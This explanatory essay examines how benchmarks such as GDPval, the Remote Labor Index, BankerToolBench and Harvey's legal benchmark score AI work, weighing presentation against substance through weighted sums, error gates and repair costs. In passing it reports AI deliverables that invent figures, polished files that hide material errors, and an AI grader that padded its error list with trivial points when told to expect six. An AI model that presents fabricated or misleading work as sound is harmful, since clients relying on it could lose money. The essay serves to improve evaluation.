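A client's taste differs from a grader's because a client can make it part of the deal, while a grader has made no such agreement with the author. In *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878), the Supreme Court of Michigan let a father refuse to pay for a portrait of his dead daughter because the artist had agreed that the father must be satisfied with it.

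### What GDPval's requests settle

Brand and Burnham (2026) summarize three of GDPval's tasks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* The full requests are more detailed, but the summaries show how much a request leaves undecided if it specifies only a file type.

| Task | What the summary specifies | What the file type leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A medical equipment maker's account manager quotes a price to a prospective client | An Excel file that follows certain World Health Organization standards | Whether the client sees the calculation or only the prices |
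| A supervisor at a private investigation firm compiles a report on an insurance claim from two field reports and some images | A PDF | Length, the order of the evidence and how to cite the field reports |
| A government service representative answers a question about a federal retirement savings plan | The text of an email | Length, tone and how much the reader already knows |

The task's purpose fills some of these gaps. The person asking about a retirement plan wants an answer they can act on, so the answer belongs near the top and technical terms need explaining. Custom fills other gaps. An insurer probably expects an investigator's report to separate observations from conclusions. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a nurse among GDPval's experts said the healthcare tasks required both clinical accuracy and professional formatting.

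GDPval's task writers also wrote scoring rubrics, which OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes as adding consistency and transparency. One rubric, shown in the documentation of the model-testing toolkit EvalScope, gives 2 points if the deliverable is an Excel workbook named "Sample" and another 5 for "Overall formatting and style of the deliverable".

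Any two graders would agree about the workbook's name. The 5-point criterion is worth more than twice as much, but it doesn't define good formatting or identify the reader. A careful grader could work out both from the task, but a hurried one could give the same score for an attractive colour scheme.

### Does "well specified" mean that the format is clear?

The experts who graded GDPval rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, 8% as underspecified and 3% as overspecified. Before that, an expert from each occupation had confirmed that a colleague could do the tasks with the context provided.

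"Well specified" means that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as professionals expect in real work. Real requests often leave the format to the person doing the job, so a request could earn this rating without mentioning format. The rating covers the whole request, so a task with precise data and a vague layout gets the same label as one that specifies both. The 89% figure is good evidence that GDPval's requests are realistic, but it doesn't measure how often graders had to supply their own presentation standard.

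Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with less guidance. They cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The short versions left out detailed formatting expectations, where to find particular data in the reference files, and how to approach the problem. Human experts graded the deliverables, and GPT-5 did worse than with the full requests.

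The experiment removed guidance on data locations, methods and formatting together, and Patwardhan and colleagues report no separate result for formatting, so we can't tell how much the formatting instructions mattered. An accountant who doesn't know which of six sheets holds the right figures may produce a wrong total in a perfect layout. Patwardhan and colleagues say that GPT-5 struggled in particular to work out the context, which suggests that the missing data locations and methods mattered a lot.

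The comparison may also have favored the human experts. Each had written the original request as well as the deliverable, so their files probably followed formatting expectations that were missing from the shortened requests given to GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues don't say which version the graders saw. If the graders saw the full one, GPT-5 could have lost marks for not following instructions it never received.

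To isolate the effect of formatting, researchers would have to delete only the sentences about format and give the graders the same shortened request as the model. If win rates still fell, the model would have failed to infer a suitable format from the task's purpose and professional conventions. That would be useful to know because clients often leave out format instructions.

### The question that graders answer

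The wording of graders' instructions can change which standard they apply. OpenAI says GDPval's graders mark an AI deliverable as "better", "as good as" or "worse than" another. In a conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues describe the same step as experts indicating which output they prefer. These are slightly different questions, since a person can prefer one memo while admitting that the other is better. Neither wording mentions a reader. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about what helps GDPval's experts judge as a paying customer would rather than by superficial characteristics.

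A comparison can also produce a winner when both files are unusable. The bankers who never rated an AI-made file "sendable as-is" could still say which of two files they preferred. Asking "would you send this?" avoids that problem by setting a minimum standard, but the answer also depends on the grader's concern for their own reputation. Someone from a cautious firm may refuse to send a memo that the intended reader would gladly accept.

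Epoch AI uses a similar minimum standard for its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the rubric points on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met what Epoch calls its employee standard. A model can evidently earn many of the points for a job without doing it as well as an employer requires.

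A third wording asks whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The grader has to set personal taste aside and think about someone else's needs. The three questions could give different verdicts on the two memos:

| Question | Whose standard it uses | Verdict on the two memos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which is better? | Whatever the grader cares about most | Either memo could win |
| Would you send this? | The grader's, or their firm's | Neither, because Memo A needs rewriting and Memo B has the wrong price |
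| Would a reasonable client accept this? | An imagined client's | Perhaps Memo A, and Memo B if the client doesn't notice the error |

The last verdict is a problem because clients often hire professionals for work they can't do or check themselves. A reasonable client could easily accept Memo B and overpay by $48m. The question should be whether a reasonable client would accept the work after learning of its errors. This problem matters less for an animated advertisement, because the client can watch all of it.

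### The Remote Labor Index

The "reasonable client" wording comes from the *Remote Labor Index*, which the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in October 2025. It has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed most of the projects for real clients. Each project has a brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The projects took freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

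Three graders each compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's, and the majority decides its rating. Either it fails, or it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and would be acceptable to a reasonable client, or it meets that standard and is better overall. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

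The researchers had tried detailed rubrics for each project and found them inadequate, particularly for design. A deliverable could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards. Graders' reasons for rejecting work help explain why. In about 400 evaluations of 2025 agents, the researchers counted four kinds of problem, and one file could have several.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
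| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes, or a robotic voice-over |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different from one view to the next |

An 8-second video breaks an explicit request, which is easy to check with a rubric. But few clients would think to write "the voice must not sound robotic" in a brief. The most common problem seems to depend largely on conventions that clients take for granted, and whoever writes the rubric may not think of them either.

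A client who orders a logo, unlike one who orders a memo, is buying its appearance, so a grader who rejects an ugly logo is judging the substance of the work.

The researchers report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, far above the 71% for GDPval. But nearly every AI deliverable failed in 2025, which makes agreement easy. Two graders who each passed 3% of files at random would agree

0.97² + 0.03² = 94%

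of the time. The graders surely did better than that on the files that were hard to judge, but the headline figure can't show it. When graders instead had to choose between two AI deliverables or call a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

For those choices, graders judge which deliverable is closer to satisfying the brief and which has the higher overall quality. The judgment about the brief decides the result unless both deliverables are acceptable. If at least one is unacceptable, good presentation therefore can't make up for being further from what the client asked for.

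Scores have risen quickly since the launch:

| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure is from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*; the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave it as 16.1% at the time. The November figure is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the Center for AI Safety also improved the setup. By July, agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes.

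GPT-5.5 had an automation rate of 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, though it won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons. The wording of the question can't explain most of that gap. The Remote Labor Index's projects take people about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks. Many also require video or 3D modelling, and models are worse at these than at documents.

Graders who imagine a client's reaction still have to open the files, as one project shows. The client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who saw only the picture could have approved it without realizing that nobody had designed the bathroom it showed.

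The Center for AI Safety built an AI grader for these projects and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The grader then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, nearly three times the share that humans passed, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3% for human graders. The Center thinks AI graders miss such faults because they can't reliably operate the software needed to inspect the files. Human graders may have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the original study, they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison with a freelancer's work, long enough to notice a robotic voice but probably not to check a financial model.

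### A rough draft that arrives finished

Suppose a manager asks for a rough draft of a sales pitch so that the team can argue about its storyline, and receives 20 finished slides. The slides' polish counts against them, because it suits neither the request nor its purpose. Many graders would still pick them over a page of notes.

A polished deck can discourage the debate the manager wanted. In Atlassian's experiment, reviewers noticed fewer flaws in a polished proposal unless it carried an "early draft" label and a request for feedback. When people made slides by hand, a client could also object to paying for wasted work, but that objection is weak if an AI model made the deck in a few minutes.

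A grader should therefore give no extra credit for polish and take marks off if the polish makes open questions look settled. A deck that says "draft" on every slide and offers two possible storylines might serve the manager as well as the notes would.

### A format that hides a caveat

A board asks for one page with one recommended price. The author arrives at $250m, but a quarter of last year's $40m earnings came from a customer who may leave. Without that customer, earnings would be $30m, and the same method would give a price of $170m (8 × $30m − $70m).

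The author must follow the board's format, but a request for one price doesn't call for a false impression of certainty. The author can usually follow the format and still show the uncertainty. For example, "$250m, or $170m if the largest customer leaves" fits on one line, and the author can cut something less important to make room. A grader who rejects this memo for mentioning two prices is reading the request too literally.

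Some formats have no room for a warning, such as a form that accepts a single number. The author should then fill in the form and put the warning in the accompanying message, or ask the client before sending anything. If a grader has to choose between a one-page memo without the warning and a page and a half with it, the longer memo is better, because it takes the board only another minute to read and omitting the warning could cost $80m.

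### A convention that nobody mentioned

If a request is only to "build a valuation model", it is unfair for a rubric to deduct marks because the model identifies inputs with a fill colour instead of a blue font. Bankers would expect blue, but the ICAEW recommends a fill colour or border, so a competent professional could choose either. The deduction would be fair if the request specified that the model was for an investment bank.

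If the client does use blue, a file that doesn't is less useful to that client, whatever the person who made it knew. A firm choosing between two finished files can take that into account. But a test meant to measure ability shouldn't mark people down for not knowing something they weren't told. Similarly, no custom would lead anyone to choose the name "Sample" in the GDPval rubric, so checking for it is fair only if the request gave it.

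Some freelancers' deliverables in the *Remote Labor Index* included features that the researchers had left out of the brief, and graders are instructed in notes to ignore those features. Graders also use the freelancer's deliverable as a guide to acceptable error, so the AI's deliverable doesn't lose marks for lacking a minor component that the freelancer's also lacks.

Telling the author about the convention is simpler still. In a general prompt, Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use a standard file type if the request didn't specify one, make most charts at least half a page wide and avoid emojis. A client could give similar instructions in a sentence or two.

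### An instruction for the two-memo task

The buyer originally asked only for a short memo advising what to pay, so graders had to decide how much a table or a wrong year should matter. The revised request below goes to both the author and the grader. Under it, Memo B fails because of the price it recommends, while Memo A passes but loses marks for putting the price last and leaving out the table.

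> Write a memo of no more than one page advising our board what to pay for the company. The directors haven't seen the accounts and will read the memo at the meeting where they vote on the price. Price the company at eight times last year's earnings, minus its debt. Put the price in the first line and show the calculation in a table. Send a Word file that we can edit. We have no template, and fonts and colours won't affect your mark as long as the text is easy to read. However well it reads, the memo fails if the price is wrong, a figure doesn't match the accounts, or it leaves out a known fact that could change the directors' votes.

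## How much presentation should count in a score

Under the buyer's revised request, a memo with a wrong price fails, however well it reads. Many tests have no such condition and simply combine separate marks for substance and presentation. The rule for combining them can change the winner even when every grader agrees on the marks.

### Three ways to combine the marks

Suppose a grader marks the two memos out of 100. Memo B still gets 60 for substance because its method and arithmetic are correct and only one input is wrong.

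| | Substance | Presentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memo A | 90 | 50 |
| Memo B | 60 | 95 |

A weighted sum gives presentation a fixed share of the total. If that share is w, and S and P are the marks for substance and presentation, the score is

(1 − w) × S + w × P

If w is the weight given to presentation, Memo A scores 90 − 40w and Memo B scores 60 + 35w. They tie at 74 when w is 0.4, so Memo B scores higher whenever presentation gets more than 40% of the weight. That threshold is Memo A's 30-point lead on substance divided by the sum of that lead and Memo B's 45-point lead on presentation, or 30 ÷ (30 + 45).

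The presentation weight at which Memo B wins depends on the substance marks. If a halo effect lifts Memo B's substance mark to 75, it wins once presentation exceeds 25% of the score. If the substance marks were 90 and 88, even a 5% weight on presentation would be enough for Memo B to win. That is harmless when the two-point gap reflects a trivial slip, but not when it is the only deduction for a wrong price in a long report.

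Another rule sets a minimum bar for each quality. A deliverable passes only if

S ≥ s and P ≥ p

where s and p are the lowest acceptable marks. With bars of 70 for substance and 40 for presentation, only Memo A passes. If the presentation bar rises to 60, neither memo does. A handsome layout can't make up for weak analysis under this rule, and excellent analysis can't make up for an unreadable layout. But a bar applies to the total mark for substance, so it can miss a single fatal error. A report with 40 correct figures and one wrong price might get 90 for substance and pass easily.

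A gate looks for the fatal error itself. The score becomes

G × [(1 − w) × S + w × P]

where G is 0 if the deliverable contains a material error and 1 if it doesn't. Memo B now scores 0 at any weight.

| Weight on presentation | Memo A | Memo B, weighted sum | Memo B, with a gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 82 | 67 | 0 |
| 40% | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| 60% | 66 | 81 | 0 |

A gate only works if someone finds the error. A grader who misses the error in the forecast figure sets G to 1, and the score is an ordinary weighted sum again. The gate stops good presentation from outweighing a known error, but it doesn't stop good presentation from masking an error in the first place.

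### The precedent in accounting

Accountants settled a similar question long ago. The Conceptual Framework of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards many countries use for company accounts, ranks the qualities of useful financial information. The Australian text, AASB's *Chapter 2—Qualitative characteristics of useful financial information*, names relevance and faithful representation as fundamental. It places understandability in a lower tier of "enhancing" qualities, along with comparability, verifiability and timeliness.

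According to ACT Wiki's *Understandability*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, clear presentation makes information more useful if it is already relevant and faithfully represented. Eduyush's *IFRS Conceptual Framework*, an exam guide, adds that enhancing qualities such as clarity can't make irrelevant or unfaithful information useful. Memo B's table presents a forecast as if it were the right basis for the price, so by this standard its clarity doesn't make it useful. Memo A's poor layout makes its correct price less useful, but the price still has value.

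The ranking doesn't excuse leaving out difficult matters to make a report easier to read. ACT Wiki notes that such omissions would make financial reports incomplete and potentially misleading. A memo that leaves out the warning about a departing customer to keep the page clean would fail for the same reason.

Poor presentation can also be a material fault in itself. Under the AASB text, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users. A pass/fail check based on this definition would reject a memo that states the right price but puts a decisive caveat where the directors won't see it.

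The IASB declines to set one numerical threshold for materiality, because materiality depends on the nature and size of an item in a particular company's report. An error of $48m matters a lot to a buyer paying $250m, but might not change anyone's view of a bank with $500bn of assets. Whoever applies a gate therefore has to know who the reader is and what they are deciding, and can't just fail every figure that is 5% out.

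The precedent doesn't fully apply to memos. Investors who read published accounts can't question the accountant or correct the figures, but a memo may go first to a colleague who will check it.

### BankerToolBench: a weighted sum with 150 criteria

BankerToolBench uses a weighted sum on a much larger scale. Its rubrics average 150 criteria per task, divided into six categories.

| Category | What the criteria check |
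| --- | --- |
| Technical correctness | Method, spreadsheet logic and key figures |
| Client readiness and presentation | Formatting, structure, naming and colour coding |
| Instruction following | Whatever the request specified, including any format |
| Transparency and auditability | Sources and disclosed assumptions |
| Internal consistency | Whether names, numbers and formulas match across files |
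| Risk and compliance | Risks, caveats and legal disclaimers |

Presentation quality also counts outside the second category, as when a source line earns credit for transparency.

A deliverable passes or fails each criterion. Lau and colleagues had bankers weight the criteria 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical), and the score is

100 × (total weight of criteria passed) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

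This can leave serious errors with little effect on the score. Suppose a rubric has 10 critical criteria, 40 major, 60 minor and 40 nice-to-have, with a total weight of 520. A file that fails two critical criteria and nothing else scores 96.2 out of 100. One that fails four critical criteria scores 92.3, the same as one that fails all 40 nice-to-have criteria.

The bankers checked that failing any critical criterion would make a deliverable unacceptable to share with a client. A file can therefore score above 95 and still not be client-ready, as Lau and colleagues warn. Passing all the critical criteria isn't enough either, since that only rules out critical failures.

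They also reported results under stricter rules, and the same model's result varied widely with the rule. At launch in April 2026, GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, about 58 out of 100, but it passed every critical criterion on only 2% of tasks. No other model did better than 1%. Bankers had rated no output ready to send as it was, so Lau and colleagues also looked for a looser pass mark. They chose a score of 80 because files above it were 3.35 times as likely as files below it to need only light edits or none. GPT-5.4 reached that mark on 16% of tasks.

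A weighted sum works almost like a gate when one fault breaks many criteria. One agent filled a merger model with typed numbers instead of live formulas, and the file scored 22. Memo B's error would lower its score far less, because the memo would fail the criteria for the earnings figure and the price but pass those for the debt, the arithmetic, the headings and the table.

Model rankings varied by category. GPT-5.4 led on technical correctness (57%), internal consistency (66%) and transparency (53%), while Claude Opus 4.6 led on client readiness and on risk and compliance (46%). Senior bankers had asked for the most weight on technical correctness and far less on client readiness, a weighting that favoured GPT-5.4 overall. Rankings also varied by type of work. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 60.3 on client and marketing materials, against 58.8 for GPT-5.4, but 49.0 on financial modelling, against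 57.5. A bank that mostly wanted pitch materials could have been right to choose Claude Opus 4.6 despite its lower overall score.

### Penalties and separate warnings

Some rubrics subtract points for errors. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points for judging chatbots' answers. An answer earns 8 to 10 points for including an essential part and 1 to 3 for an optional detail that improves clarity or precision. It loses 8 to 10 for an error that makes it fundamentally invalid. The small weights for clarity limit how much polish can add, but an invalidating error doesn't stop an answer from earning its other points. An answer that earned all of 100 available points but lost 10 for an invalidating error would score 90%.

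*FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts compliance problems separately from the score. Its rubric for analysing a company's accounts gives report quality 10 points out of 100, and also lists serious faults, such as inventing a financial figure or guaranteeing that a loan will be approved. The highest-scoring agent setup averaged 91.65 points and 0.09 compliance issues per task, or about one issue in every 11 tasks. Someone who saw only the score would not know about these issues.

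Reporting two numbers lets users apply their own standards. A lender could reject any system that ever invents figures, while a student practising credit analysis might tolerate one that occasionally does. But anyone who wants a ranking still has to combine the numbers.

### What a combined rating hides

AA-Briefcase scores each model on rubric checks, analysis and presentation, then combines the three results. When the test launched in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led on rubric checks and analysis, while Claude Opus 4.8 shared the lead on presentation, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026). Artificial Analysis says that using several kinds of check exposes work that looks polished but is wrong or poorly reasoned.

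Artificial Analysis combines the results by turning the rubric scores into simulated head-to-head matches between models, then fitting a single Elo rating to those matches and to the AI graders' comparisons of analysis and presentation. In early December 2026, the leaders on *AA-Briefcase v1.1* were Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1,811, Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,796 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,781. The margins of error are about 10 points either way, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

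The combined rating doesn't show how a model got it. The following example uses two invented models and a simple average instead of the more complicated real method.

| | Rubric checks | Analysis | Presentation | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 1,900 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,733 |
| Model Y | 1,600 | 1,700 | 1,900 | 1,733 |

A firm with a good design team should choose Model X, because its own staff can fix the slides. A firm that has already done its analysis and needs someone to lay it out should choose Model Y. Neither firm can make this choice from the average.

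A high rating also doesn't mean that the work is good. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5, the overall leader at launch, met every rubric criterion on only 3% of tasks, and that no model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks.

The test also has no gate for material errors. If it compared the two memos, Memo A would probably win on the rubric and Memo B on presentation. The analysis comparison is about which file is more thorough, rigorous and well supported, and an AI grader could easily choose Memo B because it shows its calculation. Memo B would then win two of the three comparisons despite having the wrong price.

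Separate scores also help developers find the cause of a weakness. At launch, Claude Fable 5 looked at images of its work an average of 21 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once in every ten tasks and often submitted files without looking at them. A developer whose model scores badly only on presentation knows to check for this kind of behavior.

### All-or-nothing grading in law

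The legal AI company Harvey, by contrast, gives no partial credit in its Legal Agent Benchmark. Each of the 1,250 tasks has a rubric of pass/fail criteria, and a deliverable that fails any criterion fails the task. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks in a deal isn't 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the terms or surface after closing.

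LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task about a fictional $458m acquisition. The agent reviews a set of company documents, including eight important contracts, for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, then writes a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the files.

Two outside firms run the benchmark on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. The share of criteria a model passes differs greatly from the share of tasks it passes.

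| Source and date | Model | Criteria passed | Tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 15.0% |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 8.9% |

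The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. Their setups differ, so only rows from the same source and date are comparable.

Most of the gap between the share of criteria passed and the share of tasks passed in full comes from requiring a model to pass every criterion. The median rubric in the current Artificial Analysis version has 55 criteria. A model that passed each one independently 94.4% of the time would pass all 55 on only 4% of tasks (0.944⁵⁵). Astra for Law 6.2 does better than that because its failures cluster in the harder tasks. To pass half of all tasks under the same independence assumption, a model would need to pass 98.7% of criteria.

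The December version adds a rule that a task gets no credit if the deliverable contains a material hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Artificial Analysis explains that when Harvey asked legal experts to compare pairs of otherwise comprehensive responses, hallucinations were a main factor in which one they preferred, so these experts weren't judging on presentation alone.

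To apply the gate, one AI grader lists statements that may be false and another tries to dismiss each one. They look for statements that contradict the source documents, add content those documents don't contain, or make claims about the case with no basis in the record. They don't check whether the memo states the law correctly or cites real court decisions. A memo that invents a precedent could therefore pass the gate, and would lose credit only if the rubric covered that error.

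Muse Spark 1.3's results show why the gate matters. It passed a larger share of criteria than any other model in the top 15, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and finished tenth. GPT-6.2 Astra passed fewer criteria but averaged only 0.06 material hallucinations per task, and it finished second. A rubric lists what a memo should contain, so scoring against it can easily miss false claims the model added.

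Results from Vals AI, which has no such gate, support the same conclusion. There, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 23.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16.3%. In the version with the gate, Muse Wonder Full scored 13.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0%. Muse Wonder Full averaged 0.62 material hallucinations per task in that version. The tools and AI graders also differed, so the gate may not explain the whole reversal.

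### When a small format fault counts as much as a legal error

Harvey's argument for its all-or-nothing rule concerns missed risks, but the rule applies to every criterion. Grupen and colleagues say the criteria check formatting choices as well as facts, citations, deadlines and dollar amounts. A memo that finds all nine planted issues but gets one formatting choice wrong therefore scores the same as a blank page or a memo that misses an issue.

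File names are an even clearer case. Artificial Analysis requires the exact name given in the instructions and treats a file with a slightly different name as missing, while Harvey accepts a close match. An agent that wrote an underscore instead of a hyphen could get no credit for a task, even though a client would open the file without noticing.

It isn't always obvious which faults are trivial. Artificial Analysis' *AA Briefcase Lite*, the public sample of AA-Briefcase, includes a check that a report uses the exact regulatory terms for ways of housing hens. A report fails if it says "aviary" instead of "barn", or if it groups barn and free-range hens together as "cage-free". A reader could probably work out what "aviary" meant, but "cage-free" hides a distinction that might matter to a buyer of the business. Similarly, tracked changes are a matter of formatting, but if a lawyer edits a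 contract without them, the other side may not see which clauses have changed.

All-or-nothing grading also magnifies mistakes in the test itself. Vals AI notes that Harvey removed 17 criteria that no submission could satisfy. With about 55 criteria per task, these were roughly 0.3% of the total and would barely have changed a score with partial credit. But if each was in a different task, they made 14% of the tasks impossible to pass. Errors by AI graders have the same effect. A grader that wrongly failed 1% of satisfied criteria would reject a perfect memo graded on 55 criteria about 42% of the time, if its errors were independent. The AI grader that Lau and colleagues built wrongly failed about 7% of satisfied criteria.

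One response is to allow a few misses. Artificial Analysis publishes a near-pass rate that permits one or two failed criteria but gives no credit to work with a material hallucination. Under this measure, the memo with one formatting fault gets credit, but so does a memo whose only failure is a wrong legal conclusion.

It is better to gate only the criteria whose failure would make the work unusable or misleading, and give partial credit for the rest. For example, in AutomationBench-AA, a test of agents that carry out office workflows, an agent scores zero if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone, and otherwise gets the percentage of objectives it completed. In a legal memo, a missed risk would trigger the gate, while a wrong heading style would lose a point or two. Someone still has to decide which criteria to gate and how much each of the others is worth.

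### Repair cost as a basis for weights

One way to make those decisions is to ask what a fault would cost the person who receives the file. If someone notices the fault, they have to repair it. If nobody does, the client bears the consequences. The expected cost is

(1 − m) × r + m × L

where m is the chance that nobody notices, r is the cost of the repair and L is the loss if the fault stays in.

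Memo A's faults are obvious, so m is close to zero and the only cost is the repair. If reformatting takes an analyst an hour, at $200 an hour, the repair costs $200. Memo B's repair costs about $3, because changing 46 to 40 and correcting the price takes a minute. But if nobody notices the error and the buyer pays the recommended price, the loss is $48 million, so even a 1% chance of missing it has an expected cost of $480,000.

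The two memos cost the same only if the chance of missing the error is about one in 240,000. That may exaggerate the loss, because the seller might have accepted less than $298m. If just one missed error in ten led to the full overpayment, the break-even chance would be one in 24,000. No ordinary review is that reliable. In *EduPanel*, experts checking an AI system's ratings caught fewer than half of the planted errors.

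If the grader tells a colleague about the forecast figure, the chance of missing it falls to zero and Memo B becomes cheaper to correct, at $3 compared with $200 for Memo A. But when a score is meant to predict how well a deliverable will serve its client, the grader should assume there will be no such warning.

The principle doesn't always favour substance. Suppose a company sends 2,000 employees a notice about a new expenses system, and its confusing layout wastes three minutes of each person's time. That is 100 hours, or $5,000 at $50 an hour. If the notice's opening paragraph also gives the wrong year for the company's founding, that error does almost no harm. A rubric for the notice should deduct far more for the layout than for the date.

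The formula also justifies a heavy penalty for a buried caveat. Moving the caveat to the first line takes seconds, so r is tiny, but m and L can both be large.

Graders may find both halves of the formula hard to estimate. Lau and colleagues asked bankers for something close to them: how much editing a file needed, and how likely a bad outcome was if they submitted it unchanged. When one banker gave a file one of the better ratings, another agreed well under half the time. The questions didn't cover the size of the loss, which would be another source of disagreement.

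The comparison with an hour's reformatting fails when someone has to use a document at once. If black squares have replaced the digits in Memo A and the board is about to vote, the fault does as much harm as voting without a price, even if an analyst could fix the file in a minute. Memo B is also more dangerous in that meeting, because nobody has time to check its earnings figure against the accounts. For an evacuation notice or a hospital handover sheet, which readers may have only seconds to read, legibility should be part of the pass/fail gate.

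Repair costs also change as tools improve. If an AI model can reformat Memo A for a few cents without altering its figures, a poor layout deserves a smaller deduction than it did when the job took an hour. Checking for errors may get cheaper too, but a buyer who uses an AI model to do it still has to know whether it found them all.

Repair cost is also the wrong basis for a score that is meant to measure accuracy alone, which should give presentation no weight.

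## How evaluators can tell valued presentation from hidden error

A gate for material errors does nothing until someone finds one. Evaluators can make that more likely by working in this order:

1. A checker tests the facts and calculations in both deliverables against the request and the source files.
2. The checker lists every error and its effect on the reader's decision.
3. A different grader scores presentation.
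4. Graders read the error list and say which deliverable they prefer overall.

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked graders of machine translation to mark each error as major, such as a changed meaning, or minor, such as clumsy style, before scoring the translation from 0 to 100. The researchers judged their method against a slower one, in which specialists classify every error. The two methods ranked 74 of 78 pairs of translation systems in the same order.

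Graders who gave only a score did worse. They put a human translation in the second rank, although the specialists had ranked it alone at the top. About 60% of the errors the specialists found in it were in fluency and style, so the other graders may have marked it down for how it read.

Kocmi and colleagues also tried replacing the graders' final score with a formula that subtracted five points for each major error and one for each minor error, but it ranked the systems less accurately. One reason may be that a formula can count a single mistake several times. For example, the three wrong numbers in Memo B ($46m, $368m and $298m) all come from one mistake. This is a reason to finish with an overall judgment instead of adding up the listed errors. However, the translated passages averaged only 18 words, and errors in a long report are harder to find.

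### What each step costs and can miss

Checking the facts costs the most. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a grader's first review of a GDPval task cost $86 on average, about a quarter of the $361 it cost a professional to do the task. They used median wages, so experienced checkers would cost more. *Remote Labor Index* noted in 2025 that graders could work quickly because AI deliverables often had glaring errors, and predicted that reviews would take longer as the work improved.

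A checker can verify everything in a deliverable and still overlook what it leaves out, so it helps to work out the important answers before opening either file. Someone who has already calculated $250m from the accounts will notice Memo B's price at once, however tidy its table. A second checker also helps. If each caught 44% of the errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, two working independently would catch 69% (1 − 0.56²). In practice the gain would be smaller, because both would tend to miss the same difficult errors.

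AI checkers are cheaper but inconsistent. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, six of the seven AI graders gave 0 to the copy with fabricated data, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 100. Results also depend on how the request is worded. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes a passage in which GPT-4o found one error when it wasn't told how many to expect. When told to expect six, it reported six by adding trivial points such as the spacing around punctuation. Evaluators should therefore not tell an AI checker how many errors to expect.

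An AI model can list possible errors for a person to review. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave graders translations in which an AI model had already marked possible errors. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, mainly because there were more marks. The time per passage fell only from 58 seconds to 52.

People who are given an AI model's error marks may stop looking for errors the model missed. To test this, Zouhar and colleagues planted errors and left them unmarked. Graders who had the model's marks caught 71% of the planted errors, compared with 56% for graders who worked without them, so the marks didn't make them careless. However, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a weak tendency for people reviewing AI-prepared labels to leave errors uncorrected, which saved them work.

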